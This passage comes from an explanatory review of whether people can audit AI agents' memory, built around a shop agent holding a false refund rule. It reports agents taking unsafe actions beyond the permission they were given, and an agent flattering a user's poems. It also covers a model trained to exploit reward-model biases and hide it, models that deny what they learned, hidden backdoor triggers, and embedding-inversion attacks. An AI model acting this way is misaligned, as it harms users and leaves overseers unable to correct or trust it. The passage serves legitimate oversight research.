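Even when an agent follows a note, it may apply the note more widely than a reader would. Liang and colleagues separate three sets of situations. The set sc(H) contains those in which the original conversation H justifies the behaviour, sc(m) contains those that the words of the memory cover, and sc_π(m) contains those in which the agent π acts on it. Two things can then go wrong:

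The note is too broad: some x is in sc(m) but not in sc(H)

The agent goes beyond the note: some x is in sc_π(m) but not in sc(m)

An attentive auditor could catch many overly broad notes by comparing them with the conversation. After one user waived confirmation during a minor chore, Sonnet 4.6 wrote that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". Of 599 such notes, 93.0% were broader than the instruction they came from, by an average of about two levels on a five-level scale.

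But how broad a note looked did not reliably predict how often the agent acted unsafely, so Liang and colleagues conclude that auditing the text alone is not enough. They also tested agents with raw transcripts, which contain exactly what the user said. A manager who read those transcripts would have found only permission to tidy up some files. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 still took unsafe actions in 10–60% of runs when they had only the transcripts, so they must have inferred a broader rule that was not in the text.

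With some notes, the problem is even harder to spot. In another experiment, users described a painful event, such as losing a job, and asked for kindness. The agents made notes of this and later compared pairs of poems in which the user had supposedly written the weaker one. Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's poem in 55% of pairs, up from 21% without memory. About half of the notes contained no explicit rule for judging the user's work, but the 55% figure averages over notes with and without one. Liang and colleagues tested mostly Claude models, in scenarios they had designed to bring out such failures, so the rates are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use.

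Storing a rule as code can narrow the gap between what a person reads and what the machine does. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an agent that has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. An earlier version kept its rules in prose, which it could not run against its record of past moves. The later version writes them as scripts, so it knows a rule needs revising when the script doesn't match the record. The shop could store its limit as a line of code that tests whether an amount is below 50, and run it on last year's refunds to see which ones it would have allowed. The line would mean the same to the manager and the computer, but it would protect the shop only if the payment system ran it.

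### Terse and coded notes

So far the agents' notes have been in ordinary prose. That could change as developers train models to write memories by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different behaviors and training strengthens those that earn a reward. Hu and colleagues expect that memory systems trained entirely this way may eventually dominate.

*Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (2026) trains a memory writer by rewarding it for retaining evidence and for helping another model answer questions, and penalising it for letting the store grow. The training does not reward notes for being clear to people. The penalty also favours dropping details that later questions rarely need, such as the fact that a refund limit was only a suggestion for December. In *BetaMem* (2026), a system for agents that act in physical surroundings, a trained writer used fewer tokens for each update it stored, but nothing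 suggests that its shorter notes were in code.

Models can use very compressed notes. *SemanticZip* (2026) shortens a travel request to symbols such as "LIS" for Lisbon and "4d" for four days, and relies on a model to expand them. A person could guess what most of these symbols mean. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) investigates strings that models can write and read but people can't. The researchers asked for the compression in both cases, so neither paper shows that agents would adopt it unprompted.

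The best evidence on unprompted changes concerns chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, and applies to memory only by analogy. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, analyse training that rewards only a correct final answer. The probability that a model gives answer y to question x is a sum over every reasoning text z that it might write on the way:

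π(y | x) = Σ_z π(z | x) π(y | x, z)

Because the reward depends only on the total, training can favour a strange z as long as the right answer tends to follow it. Sullivan and Koller prove that this kind of training sets no limit on how far a model's language can drift from human language, whereas training on example texts does. The proof doesn't show how likely such drift is. In their experiments, the model's language drifted further under reward training than under training on examples when the model had to learn a task it couldn't already do.

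Text that has drifted can still read like ordinary language. In one of Sullivan and Koller's examples, a model's reasoning treats the cost of a dog and the cost of grooming it as the same thing. The manager would notice a string of symbols in the refund file, but she might miss a similar change in meaning, such as the agent starting to count its own check of an order as "approval".

Like a chain of thought, a memory is text that a model writes for later use, and training may reward only the eventual answer. However, a different model may read the memory. *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* trains only the writer, so its notes have to make sense to a model that has had no chance to learn a private code. A private code seems more likely in Memory-R1, an earlier system that trains both the writer and the reader. None of these works shows a trained agent inventing a private code for its memory.

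A developer could use a version of the change-the-note test to check whether the notes carry information that people can't see. She would rewrite the notes in plain words, keep everything a person can find in them, and run the agent again. If the agent did much worse, the original wording probably carried hidden information.

### A place to intervene

Defenders of readable memory can accept most of this and reply that a flawed record still gives people something they can correct. Liu and Zhao's experiment supports them, because replacing a distorted note with a correct one prevented most of the failures. So does the study by Cloos and colleagues, in which the island agent built better towers after the researchers erased one false belief from its files.

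Zhang and colleagues also had nine developers use MemoSync on their own projects for a week. One saw the agent cite an incorrect memory and stopped it immediately. Another left the agent to work unattended and later found that the audit had flagged a rule the agent had not followed. That developer said the mistake would otherwise have gone unnoticed. These are anecdotes from a small group, but with learned memory, neither developer would have had text to read unless someone had first decoded the model's internal states.

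The reply is a good reason to keep memory readable, but it does not show that reading the notes is enough to explain what the agent does. When the manager finds "Refunds under €500 need no approval", she has a plausible explanation for the €300 payment, and she can test it by correcting the note and giving the agent the same request again. If the agent still pays, she should check the logs of earlier refunds, since Zhao and colleagues found that agents relied more on raw records than on the lessons drawn from them.

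## Whether embeddings and learned memory can be turned back into text

If the shop's refund rule existed only as numbers, the manager would have no note to correct. Software could translate the numbers into words for her, and researchers have built such tools for both embeddings and a model's internal states. These tools recover much of the content but often get details wrong, so a €50 refund limit might come out as €500.

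### Guessing a text from its embedding

Embedding inversion is the reconstruction of a text from its embedding. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, treated it as a search. Given a stored embedding e and the embedding model φ that produced it, they looked for the text x whose own embedding is most similar to e:

x̂ = argmax_x cos(φ(x), e)

Nobody could try every possible text, so the method uses two trained models. The first makes a rough guess at the text from its embedding alone. A program then embeds the guess and compares the result with the original embedding. The second model receives the guess, both embeddings and the difference between them, and writes a corrected text. The program can repeat the comparison and correction for up to 50 rounds.

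In one example, the hidden text describes Nabo Gass, a German artist born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The guesses improved as follows:

| Round | Birth date in the guess | Birthplace in the guess | Similarity to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | 0.85 |
| 2 | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | 0.99 |
| 3 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | 0.99 |
| 4 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | 1.00 |

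The method's first guess was never exactly right on Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens. After 50 rounds of correction, with several candidates kept in each round, it recovered 92% of the passages exactly. The note "Refunds under €500 need no approval" is shorter than these passages.

With an OpenAI embedding model of the time, the method exactly recovered 60.9% of texts about 32 tokens long but only 8.0% of texts about 81 tokens long, although it still recovered most of the words in the longer texts. Morris and colleagues didn't test texts above 128 tokens. Paterson's memoryfield allows up to about 1,300 words per embedding, and it is unclear how much of a text that long anyone could recover.

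### Newer models and easier attacks

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, applied the same method to two commercial embedding models and an older open one, using texts of 60 to 80 characters. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the share of texts recovered exactly ranged from 9.8% for code snippets to 47.4% for health questions. These rates are lower than the 92% from 2023, but they don't show that newer embeddings are safer, because Elaasar and Lopes used different texts, allowed only five rounds of correction and kept one candidate at a time.

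Training their attack on five graphics processors took about 32 hours for the open model and about 61 hours for each commercial one. Other attacks need less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes one called ALGEN. The attacker trains a text generator for a different embedding model, then learns a simple mapping from the victim's embeddings to that model's. Another, Zero2Text, needs no training beforehand because it uses an ordinary language model to generate candidate sentences and adjusts the mapping as it runs. All the attacks in this comparison require either access to the victim's embedding model or some leaked texts with their embeddings.

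An attacker who doesn't know which model produced the embeddings may still be able to recover some of the text. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) presents vec2vec, which learns to translate one model's embeddings into another's format without any examples of the same text embedded by both. It is trained to produce translations that resemble real embeddings from the second model and that match the original embeddings when translated back. An attacker could then use an inversion tool built for the second model on the translated embeddings.

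### Adding noise to embeddings

One defence is to add a little random noise to each embedding before storing it:

φ_noisy(x) = φ(x) + λε

Here ε is random noise and λ sets its strength. Morris and colleagues found that at λ = 0.01, search quality fell by about 2%, while the score for reconstructed text fell to 13% of its earlier level. However, they had not trained their inversion models on noisy embeddings, and they warned that an attacker who did so might reconstruct the text more accurately. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) follows up on this warning with a system that learns to remove the noise from an embedding before inverting it.

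*TextCrafter* (2025) proposes a more selective defence. A private network learns what noise to add to the embeddings, using a classifier that detects personal information. Stronger noise protects the text better but may make the embeddings less useful.

Storing customers' complaints only as embeddings does not hide their content, and the value of noise is still disputed. The shop should therefore protect its embeddings as carefully as the messages they came from. Elaasar and Lopes recommend the same access controls and retention rules for both.

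### Why a close reconstruction is weak evidence

Small errors in reconstructed text matter more to an auditor, who needs the exact words of a particular entry, than to a thief, who benefits from stealing a thousand embeddings even if many of the reconstructions are slightly wrong. Morris and colleagues recovered 89% of full names from a set of clinical notes, but in one note "Rhona Arntson" became "Rhona Arpson". An auditor who searched customer records for "Rhona Arpson" would find no one or, worse, the wrong person.

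Similarity scores don't reveal such errors. The second guess about Nabo Gass scored 0.99 even though it had the wrong day and town. Elaasar and Lopes report that reconstructed health questions averaged 97.9 out of 100 for similarity in meaning, although fewer than half were exact. In one of their examples, a question about early warning signs of diabetes in adults became a question about symptoms and treatment. They did not measure how often names and numbers were reconstructed correctly. The shop's correct limit and the false one differ by one zero, so a reconstruction could easily show the wrong one.

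If the manager has the embedding model, she can get stronger evidence by embedding the sentence with €50 and the sentence with €500, then seeing which one reproduces the stored numbers. Morris and colleagues treat a perfect match as proof of the original text, because different texts rarely share an embedding. This check works only if she tries the exact wording and no noise has been added to the stored numbers.

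She would rarely need to turn an embedding back into text, because most vector stores keep the text beside the embedding. She could more usefully embed the stored text again and compare the result with the stored embedding, which would show whether somebody had changed the text without updating the index.

### Activation oracles

Learned memory is harder to read than embeddings because no single list of numbers represents a sentence. Researchers have instead trained decoders for activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer for each token in a prompt.

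Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. Their oracle is a copy of the model under study with a small trained add-on. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as "What is this person's favorite food?" At each placeholder, the program adds an activation v to the oracle's own internal state h, after scaling v to the same length:

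h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. Scaling an activation of (0, 2) to that length gives (0, 5), and h′ is (3, 9).

The training set had about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about instructions the studied model had received, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text it had read. In the rest, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the tokens whose activations it was given.

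The most relevant experiment for learned memory tested facts stored in a model's weights. The researchers invented 100 people with six attributes each, such as a favourite food and a country of origin, and fine-tuned models on their biographies. They then gave each model only a sentence containing a person's name and asked the oracle about that person's attributes. The oracle answered about 14% of the questions correctly for three open models, compared with about 5% for a version without the oracle training. For Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, the oracle answered 35% correctly. It therefore recovered some facts that were not in the prompt, but missed most of what the models had learned.

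In another test, models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool for reading activations.

An oracle's wrong answers often sound confident. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracle frequently guesses incorrectly and that they did not train it to express uncertainty. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) also reports that answers can be vague and that it is difficult to check whether they reflect the activation. An oracle may also reconstruct the surrounding text and answer from that. For example, if a customer has just mentioned a €500 refund, the oracle might report that figure even if the agent has no rule about it.

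Oracles can also miss information. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles that fail to detect particular concepts, so an oracle may report nothing about refunds even if the agent has learned something about them.

### Natural-language autoencoders

An oracle needs a question, and an auditor often doesn't know what to ask. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed this requirement. In their method, one model describes an activation in ordinary English, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards the pair for making the error small:

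error = ‖h − AR(AV(h))‖²

The AV model writes the description, and the AR model rebuilds the activation h from it. The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained, which compares the error in the rebuilt activation with the error from always guessing the average activation. If the rebuilt activation has an error of 3 and the average guess has an error of 10, the fraction is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

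Anthropic has used the method to audit its models before release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions showed the model treating the user as a Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. An auditor using an oracle would have had to think to ask about the user's native language.

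The method also recovered a belief that training had put into a model's weights. Researchers had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 on invented documents, including a fictional Oxford study about biases in the models that score AI answers, and then taught it to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. The descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study, even for unrelated prompts. This is encouraging for reading learned memory, but the autoencoder began as a copy of the altered model, so its own weights also contained the belief. The result also depended on the layer, as descriptions from an autoencoder for a later layer mentioned particular biases but not the general idea behind them.

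### False details in fluent descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. These claims were usually on the right subject. For example, one description of a passage about Korean history named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. The researchers advise readers to trust themes more than details, and to give more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens.

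*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this weakness. A scoring model ranked the true description of an activation above descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternatives were fluent copies of the true description with one, two or four false claims, the scoring model ranked the true one higher only 56% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training rewards a description for distinguishing one activation from others, which it can do even with a detail wrong. A description of the shop's agent might well show that it was thinking about refunds and approvals, but the manager should not rely on the figure given with them.

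Researchers have had some success reducing these errors. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had another model reward true claims and penalise false ones briefly at the end of training, which made the descriptions considerably more accurate. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions avoided errors mainly by becoming vague. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) instead trained descriptions to capture the whole range of activations that could fit them, which curbed the growth of invented details.

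More training doesn't reliably help. On some of Bazzani and Mossing's tests, the descriptions became less useful for auditing even as the rebuilt activations became more accurate. They also cite a study in which several tools, including natural-language autoencoders, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. So the manager would still need something like the change-the-note test to learn whether a rule guides the agent.

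### What a model can put into words

A decoder that produces sentences may miss content that is hard to put into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied which of its internal representations a model can report. Two neuroscientists, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), report in their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that Gurnee and colleagues found a reportable part of the model's state, the "J-space", within a band of intermediate layers.

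According to an online summary of the work, *A global emergent workspace in language models (J-space)*, the J-space affects how the model performs on tasks that need flexible reasoning. The model doesn't use it for much of its ordinary work, including speaking fluently and recalling simple facts, and could still hold a normal conversation when the researchers blocked it.

If this is right, a learned refund rule could affect a payment without the agent ever being able to report the rule. This is only a possibility, since the experiments did not test agents with stored rules. An external decoder reads the whole activation, so it might pick up some of what the model can't report about itself. For example, Bazzani and Mossing found that a small model guessed an essay writer's native language more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay. But Fraser-Taliente and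 colleagues worry that any method that relies on words will miss some content. Their example is a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, which may be unable to describe the trigger even when other tools can detect it in the activations.

### Activations during a run and memory on disk

The tests of oracles and autoencoders all used activations from a model processing a prompt. No published test appears to have used memory that an agent wrote in one session and saved for another, such as a cartridge, the memory network in Titans or the pool in MemoryLLM. Tests of embedding inversion have used web passages, clinical notes and instructions, not agents' notes. Their results should still carry over to agents' memory more easily than those for oracles and autoencoders, because a vector store contains the same kind of embedding.

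The closest results for learned memory come from comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. Karvonen and colleagues ran both versions on the same prompt, subtracted one set of activations from the other and gave the difference to their oracle. An auditing program using the oracle's answers could typically tell what the training was about, such as risky financial advice, but not that something was wrong with the model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an autoencoder made for one model loses little accuracy on lightly fine-tuned versions of it. A company that updated its agent's weights every week might therefore be able to use one autoencoder for many versions.

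But activations depend on the prompt. If the agent is answering a question about delivery times, its activations may contain no trace of the refund rule, although the rule is still in its weights. The manager would have to choose prompts that bring the rule up, which is hard unless she already suspects it. She couldn't decode everything the agent does instead, because an autoencoder produces about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to decode every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

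### Asking the agent what it remembers

The manager could skip the decoders and ask the agent, "What do you know about refund approvals?" In the experiment with invented people, asking the fine-tuned models directly worked far better than using the oracle, and they correctly answered over 80% of open questions about those people. A clear answer gives her something specific to check, but the agent may invent a rule because her question suggests one.

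The manager learns less about the memory when the agent doesn't report a rule than when it does. When Karvonen and colleagues rephrased open questions as yes-or-no questions, the same models that had answered the open versions well did little better than chance. If the manager asked, "Is there a rule that refunds under €500 need no approval?", the agent might say no and still apply the rule an hour later.

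A model may also have learned to conceal information it contains. Karvonen and colleagues tested models that had learned the user's gender and tailored their answers to it, but had also learned to deny this when asked. The best way to extract secrets from these and similar models through conversation alone was to begin a sentence such as "The secret is" and have the model finish it.

A small calculation shows how much the manager can conclude from silence. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent holds the false rule, and that an agent with the rule would mention it 80% of the time. An agent without the rule never mentions it. If she asks and hears nothing about it:

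P(rule | silence) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.17

The chance has fallen from one in two to one in six. If the agent has learned to always hide the rule, the 0.2 becomes 1 and the chance stays at one in two. She usually can't tell which case she is in, and repeating the question ten times doesn't help if the agent hides the rule every time.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise another problem with asking a model about its earlier behaviour. When the model answers, it can draw new conclusions from the whole conversation, so it may report a reason that did not influence what it did. If the manager asks why the agent paid €300, the agent could look back at the payment and infer a rule that would justify it.

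She would learn more by watching how a copy of the agent handles test requests, as in the change-the-note test. These tests have gaps too, because a rule that applies only in December, or only to one supplier, will stay hidden until a request meets its conditions.

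## Finding everything an agent holds on one subject

If the agent's memory is text, the manager can search for the false rule instead of working out which request would reveal it. But developers design memory search mainly for the agent, which can work with one useful entry, while the manager needs every entry on the subject. If she corrects four versions of the rule and misses a fifth, the agent may later retrieve that one and pay another refund. Testing whether a deletion worked also requires a search that finds every entry.

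For an audit, recall is the share of the entries on a subject that a search returns:

recall = relevant entries found / all relevant entries

A nearest-neighbour index can have perfect recall, in the narrow sense that it returns the entries closest to the question, and still miss some of what the agent holds on the subject. For example, it may return the ten closest entries when the eleventh is also relevant.

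Suppose the shop's store now holds 10,000 entries, and five of them could lead the agent to pay a large refund without asking:

```
1  Refunds under €500 need no approval.
2  Paid refunds below €500 without approval, in line with policy.
3  Routine payments to customers do not need sign-off.
4  Small refunds go through automatically.
5  Late parcel: give the money back at once if it's below 500 euros.
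```

### Exact words and ranked keywords

An exact word search returns every entry that contains a given string, with no ranking or cut-off. If it returns nothing, the string is not in the store, but the belief may be stored in other words. A search for "€500" finds entries 1 and 2. It misses entry 4, "Small refunds go through automatically", which gives no figure, and entry 5, where the amount appears as "500 euros". Searching for "refund" as well adds entry 4, and searching for "500" adds entry 5. Entry 3 turns up only if the manager thinks to search for "payment" or "sign-off".

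BM25, a standard method of ranked keyword search, takes several words at once and puts the best matches first. An entry scores more when it contains more of the query's words, contains them more often, or is short. Rare words count for more than common ones. In a common version, the weight of a word that occurs in n of N entries is:

weight = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

If "sign-off" occurs in 10 of the 10,000 entries and "customer" occurs in 5,000, their weights are about 6.9 and 0.7. The ranking helps the manager when a query matches hundreds of entries, but an entry with none of the query's words scores zero. Entries 3 and 5, for example, score zero for the query "refunds without approval".

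Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, measured how much BM25 depends on shared words. They took a small set of documents about what people like and replaced the items with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". BM25's score fell by more than 89%, while the score of Qwen3, an embedding model, fell by 38.9%.

### Where a top-k search stops

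An embedding search could find entries 3 and 5 because they are close in meaning to a question about refunds without approval. But it usually returns a fixed number of entries, k, even if more are relevant. If twelve entries are relevant and k is ten, recall can't exceed 10/12, or 83%. Recall may well be lower, because forty harmless records of past refunds could rank above the lesson about routine payments.

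The manager can raise k, the number of entries a search returns, but no similarity score marks where the relevant entries end. Every entry has some similarity to the question, so a search with a large enough k returns the whole store, ranked by similarity.

Weller and colleagues also prove a limit on what embeddings can return. They assume that every set of k entries should be the top result for some question, and that the entries in the set should beat all others by a fixed gap in score. Each set then needs its own question vector, and the vectors for different sets must lie a certain distance apart. Only so many fit into a space with d dimensions (the number of numbers in each embedding). With C(n, k) as the number of possible sets of k from n entries, and 2γ as the gap:

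C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

With a gap of 0.2, γ is 0.1 and the right-hand side is 11^d. For sets of ten from the shop's 10,000 entries, C(n, k) is about 2.7 × 10³³, so the embeddings need at least 33 dimensions. For sets of 1,000 from a million entries, they need at least 3,296. The largest embeddings in research have around 4,096 dimensions, and large web search systems mostly use fewer than 1,000. The bound therefore doesn't rule out embeddings for a shop looking for a dozen entries, though real models need more dimensions than the bound requires.

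### The LIMIT test and the replies to it

The same paper's practical test, LIMIT, is more worrying for auditors. It contains 50,000 short documents, each listing things one person likes, and 1,000 questions such as "Who likes apples?" Exactly two documents answer each question. Weller and colleagues drew these pairs from a pool of 46 documents so that the questions cover nearly every possible pair in the pool.

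*Retrieval Faces Hard Limits* reports that single-vector models, which represent each document by one embedding, found fewer than 20% of the right documents in their first 100 results. The best, Promptriever, found 19%, and Google's Gemini Embeddings found about 10%. BM25, a keyword search method, found nearly 90% because the questions and documents used the same words. A multi-vector model, which keeps a small embedding for each token, found 65%. Training a single-vector model on similar examples barely helped.

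LIMIT's documents resemble the profiles an agent might keep of its users, each containing dozens of unrelated facts. If the refund rule were one line in a supplier's long profile, the profile's single embedding might barely reflect it.

In *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, Archish S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) dispute the explanation but not the scores. They point out that 2k + 1 dimensions are enough to return any set of k documents, which is only five dimensions for LIMIT's pairs. This result is compatible with the bound above because it doesn't require a fixed gap in score. But it means that a shortage of dimensions can't be the only reason models with thousands of them fail. Weller and colleagues' own results also suggest this, since 12 dimensions were enough for the 46 documents when they optimised the vectors directly.

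Wikum, Mishra and colleagues traced much of the problem to the question's embedding (*Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, October 2026). They left the stored document embeddings unchanged and computed, for each question, a vector that ranked the right documents as high as possible. On nearly all of 20 datasets, including LIMIT, these vectors achieved a recall of at least 95%, while the vectors that embedding models produced for the questions rarely achieved more than 50%. One model learned LIMIT's training questions perfectly but scored 6.8% on new questions about the same 46 documents. Wikum and colleagues caution that a different training method might narrow the gap.

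If the search misses entries because of the question's embedding, the manager may find more by wording the question in several ways than by asking once and reading further down the list. She could search for "paying customers back without a manager" and "rules about small payments" as well as "refund approval".

A multi-vector store may also help. The fine-tuned multi-vector model in Wikum and colleagues' study scored 99.8% on LIMIT's new questions. Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) prove in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* that, for some families of questions, single embeddings must be exponentially large to rank every relevant document above the rest, while multi-vector embeddings can be far smaller.

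### Reading the files in turn

A model can also search by opening files and reading them. It could recognise all five entries as versions of the same rule without relying on shared words or a good embedding. What it misses depends on which files it opens and when it stops. An agent that chooses files by name might never open the supplier notes. Letta also keeps conversation history outside the memory folder, with a separate search, so a model that read every memory file would still miss the supervisor's original remark.

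The safest way to find everything an agent holds on one subject is to have a model read all of the agent's memories. Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 46 documents and 1,000 questions in one prompt, and it answered every question correctly. The best embedding model they tested on the same documents found fewer than 60% of the relevant ones in its first two results. Mem0 estimates that 10,000 memories come to over 300,000 tokens. That is too much for a model to read each time a customer asks a question, but a program could pass it to a model in a few batches for an occasional audit.

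### What MemAudit recovered from five memory systems

In *MEMAUDIT*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared reading an agent's whole memory store with searching it, and found that reading all of it does not guarantee finding everything. They created 50 simulated users with 31 hidden traits each, such as a preference for blunt feedback or a past experience that still affects the user's decisions. An assistant helped each user with everyday tasks that never named the traits, and saved what it learned. A model then tried to work out each trait from the assistant's memory, and another model scored the answers from 0 to 1.

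The first model had either the whole store or only the five entries that the system's own search returned for that trait:

| Memory system | Score from the whole store | Score from the top five entries |
|---|---|---|
| Word-for-word transcripts | 0.624 | 0.503 |
| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 0.613 | 0.473 |
| A-Mem (linked notes) | 0.611 | 0.540 |
| Mem-T (a trained model manages the store) | 0.130 | 0.465 |

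A-Mem ranks third when the model reads the whole store and first when it reads five entries. The top three whole-store scores are too close to rank firmly, but there is a clear drop when the model reads only five entries. For these three systems, the share of traits recovered, among those users had revealed in conversation, fell by 8 to 18 percentage points because the search failed to return information that was in the store.

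Scores fell most for one-off events. For Mem0, the score for past events fell from 0.423 to 0.242, while the score for preferences about how the assistant should help fell only from 0.765 to 0.736. The supervisor's remark about December is a one-off event, so an auditor who relied on top-five results could easily miss it.

The model recovered only 67% of the traits that users had revealed when it was given the whole store of transcripts. The transcripts contained every word of the conversations, so some of the shortfall must come from the model's reading or from the scoring. Mem-T's whole-store score was low because its stores, which averaged 471 entries of about 1,000 characters each, overflowed the reading model's context window. Reading them in batches might have avoided this.

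Task success rates did not reveal any of these gaps. Every system completed more than 99.8% of the tasks, as did an assistant with no memory.

The users were synthetic and all based in the United States, and models did most of the scoring. A manager could also ask for fifty results instead of five. Each search looked for a single trait, so the benchmark measures whether a search can find a piece of information, but not whether it finds every copy.

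### The chance of finding all five

Suppose a search finds each of the shop's five entries with probability 0.9, and that finding one has no bearing on finding another. The chance of finding all five is:

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

If five entries each hold a version of the same rule, and a search has an independent 90% chance of finding each one, there is a 41% chance that it misses at least one. To have a 95% chance of finding all five, the search would need about a 99% chance of finding each.

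In practice, misses are correlated. A model derived entry 2 from entry 1, and both contain "refunds", "€500" and "approval", so a search for any of these words finds both. A search for "refund" misses every entry that doesn't contain the word. In the extreme case, a search has a 90% chance of finding all five entries and a 10% chance of finding none. It still misses half an entry on average, but the failures are harder to notice. A manager who finds three versions of the rule has reason to keep looking, while one who finds none may conclude that there are none.

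Repeating a search with the same query on the same store will usually miss the same entries. A second search method helps if it misses different entries. If it also finds each entry with probability 0.9, independently of the first, both methods miss a given entry only 1% of the time, and the chance of finding all five rises to 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95. VentureBeat reports that the LIMIT researchers recommend combining search methods. It also reports that one warning sign is a system that keeps returning one relevant document when there should be several. The manager can check for this by searching for a subject on which she already knows of several entries.

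Using two search methods also gives her a rough estimate of how many relevant entries she has missed. Suppose a word search finds eight, an embedding search finds six, and four are in both lists. The word search found four of the embedding search's six, which suggests that it finds about two-thirds of all relevant entries. If so, the total is about twelve. She has seen ten different entries, so about two remain. If both methods tend to miss the same entries, the true number is higher.

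### MOSS and searches that anyone can run again

An auditor may also have to show someone else how she searched. For this reason, Lacasse, Hatier and Baker (2026), in *Memory-Orchestrated Semantic System (MOSS)*, argue that an agent's memory should be searchable by explicit database queries. In their system, a model identifies what a question is about and which features matter, such as dates, people or concepts. Software turns this into an SQL query, which the database runs and the system logs. No model takes part in running the query, so the same query on the same data always gives the same result.

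If the shop's agent worked this way, the manager could open the log for the €300 refund, see which query the agent ran, and run it again. She would need a copy of the database from that day, since later entries could change the result. An embedding search can also be repeatable if its index, model and data stay fixed. The stronger argument for SQL is that a person can read the query's condition. If the query selected entries containing "refund", she could see why it left out the lesson about routine payments. The database also returns every match unless the query sets a limit.

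A repeatable search can still miss relevant passages. Lacasse and colleagues acknowledge that a model still chooses the query, and it may choose a different one next time. Searches by concept also depend on labels that software assigned earlier. MOSS has 322,662 concept labels for 110,183 conversation segments, or about three per segment, so a passage that mentions refunds only briefly may have no refund label.

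The evidence for MOSS comes from one scholar's use of it for about a year from May 2025. Lacasse and colleagues report that they could trace wrong answers to a bad query or a gap in the indexing, but they have not benchmarked the system or compared it with other memory systems. Their account shows that the design can work for one person over a long period, but not how much of the relevant material the queries find.

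### Searching learned memory

If the memory is text, the manager could in principle read all 10,000 entries and count the relevant ones. Learned memory has no entries to count, so nobody can calculate what share of the relevant information a search has found. She can only try cues, by questioning the model or decoding its activations, and she can't tell when she has tried enough.

Some designs give a person searching for one subject, such as refunds, slightly more information. If a developer trains a separate cartridge for each document, the person can list the documents. With sparse memory fine-tuning, software can list the slots that a sentence about refunds uses, but other facts may use the same slots.

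If the developer kept the training text, she can search it with any of the methods for text. She would then know what the model was trained on, but not everything it learned. A model trained on records of a hundred unapproved refunds might learn the rule even if none of them stated it.

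## Append-only logs, version control and in-place rewriting

When the manager finds the false refund rule in a text memory, she will also want to know when it was added, what it replaced and who or what wrote it. She can find out only if the system has kept the earlier text. An append-only log never changes old entries, so she can reconstruct what the memory contained on any date. With in-place rewriting, a model overwrites the earlier text to give the agent one short, current account.

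The argument for rewriting starts with the agent's needs. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), which compares memory systems for tool-using agents, provisionally recommends overwriting facts that get revised, such as addresses and schedules. Agents that retrieved old and new values together averaged them, asked which was right, or picked the old one. Qin (2026) adds in *Memory of Memory* that a system that stores everything and sorts it out later has to settle the same conflict every time the subject comes up.

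An append-only log keeps earlier entries, so people can still find them if a model misjudges a conflict between facts. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of conflict. A fact may have changed, as when a shop raises its limit from €50 to €75. A stored fact may have been wrong all along. Or both facts may hold in different circumstances, as when a higher limit applies only in December. If a model overwrites €50 with €500, it treats a possible December exception as a permanent change, and nobody who reads the file in January can tell that the limit was ever lower.

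### Dated entries and two kinds of time

The simplest log puts a date on each entry:

```
1 October     manager              Refund limit: €50
2 December    agent, session 118   Refund limit: €500
20 January    manager              Refund limit: €50
```

A program that reads all three entries and keeps the last one gets the current limit. If it stops at 10 December, it gets the limit that was in the agent's memory that day. The manager's correction is a new entry, so the mistake stays visible.

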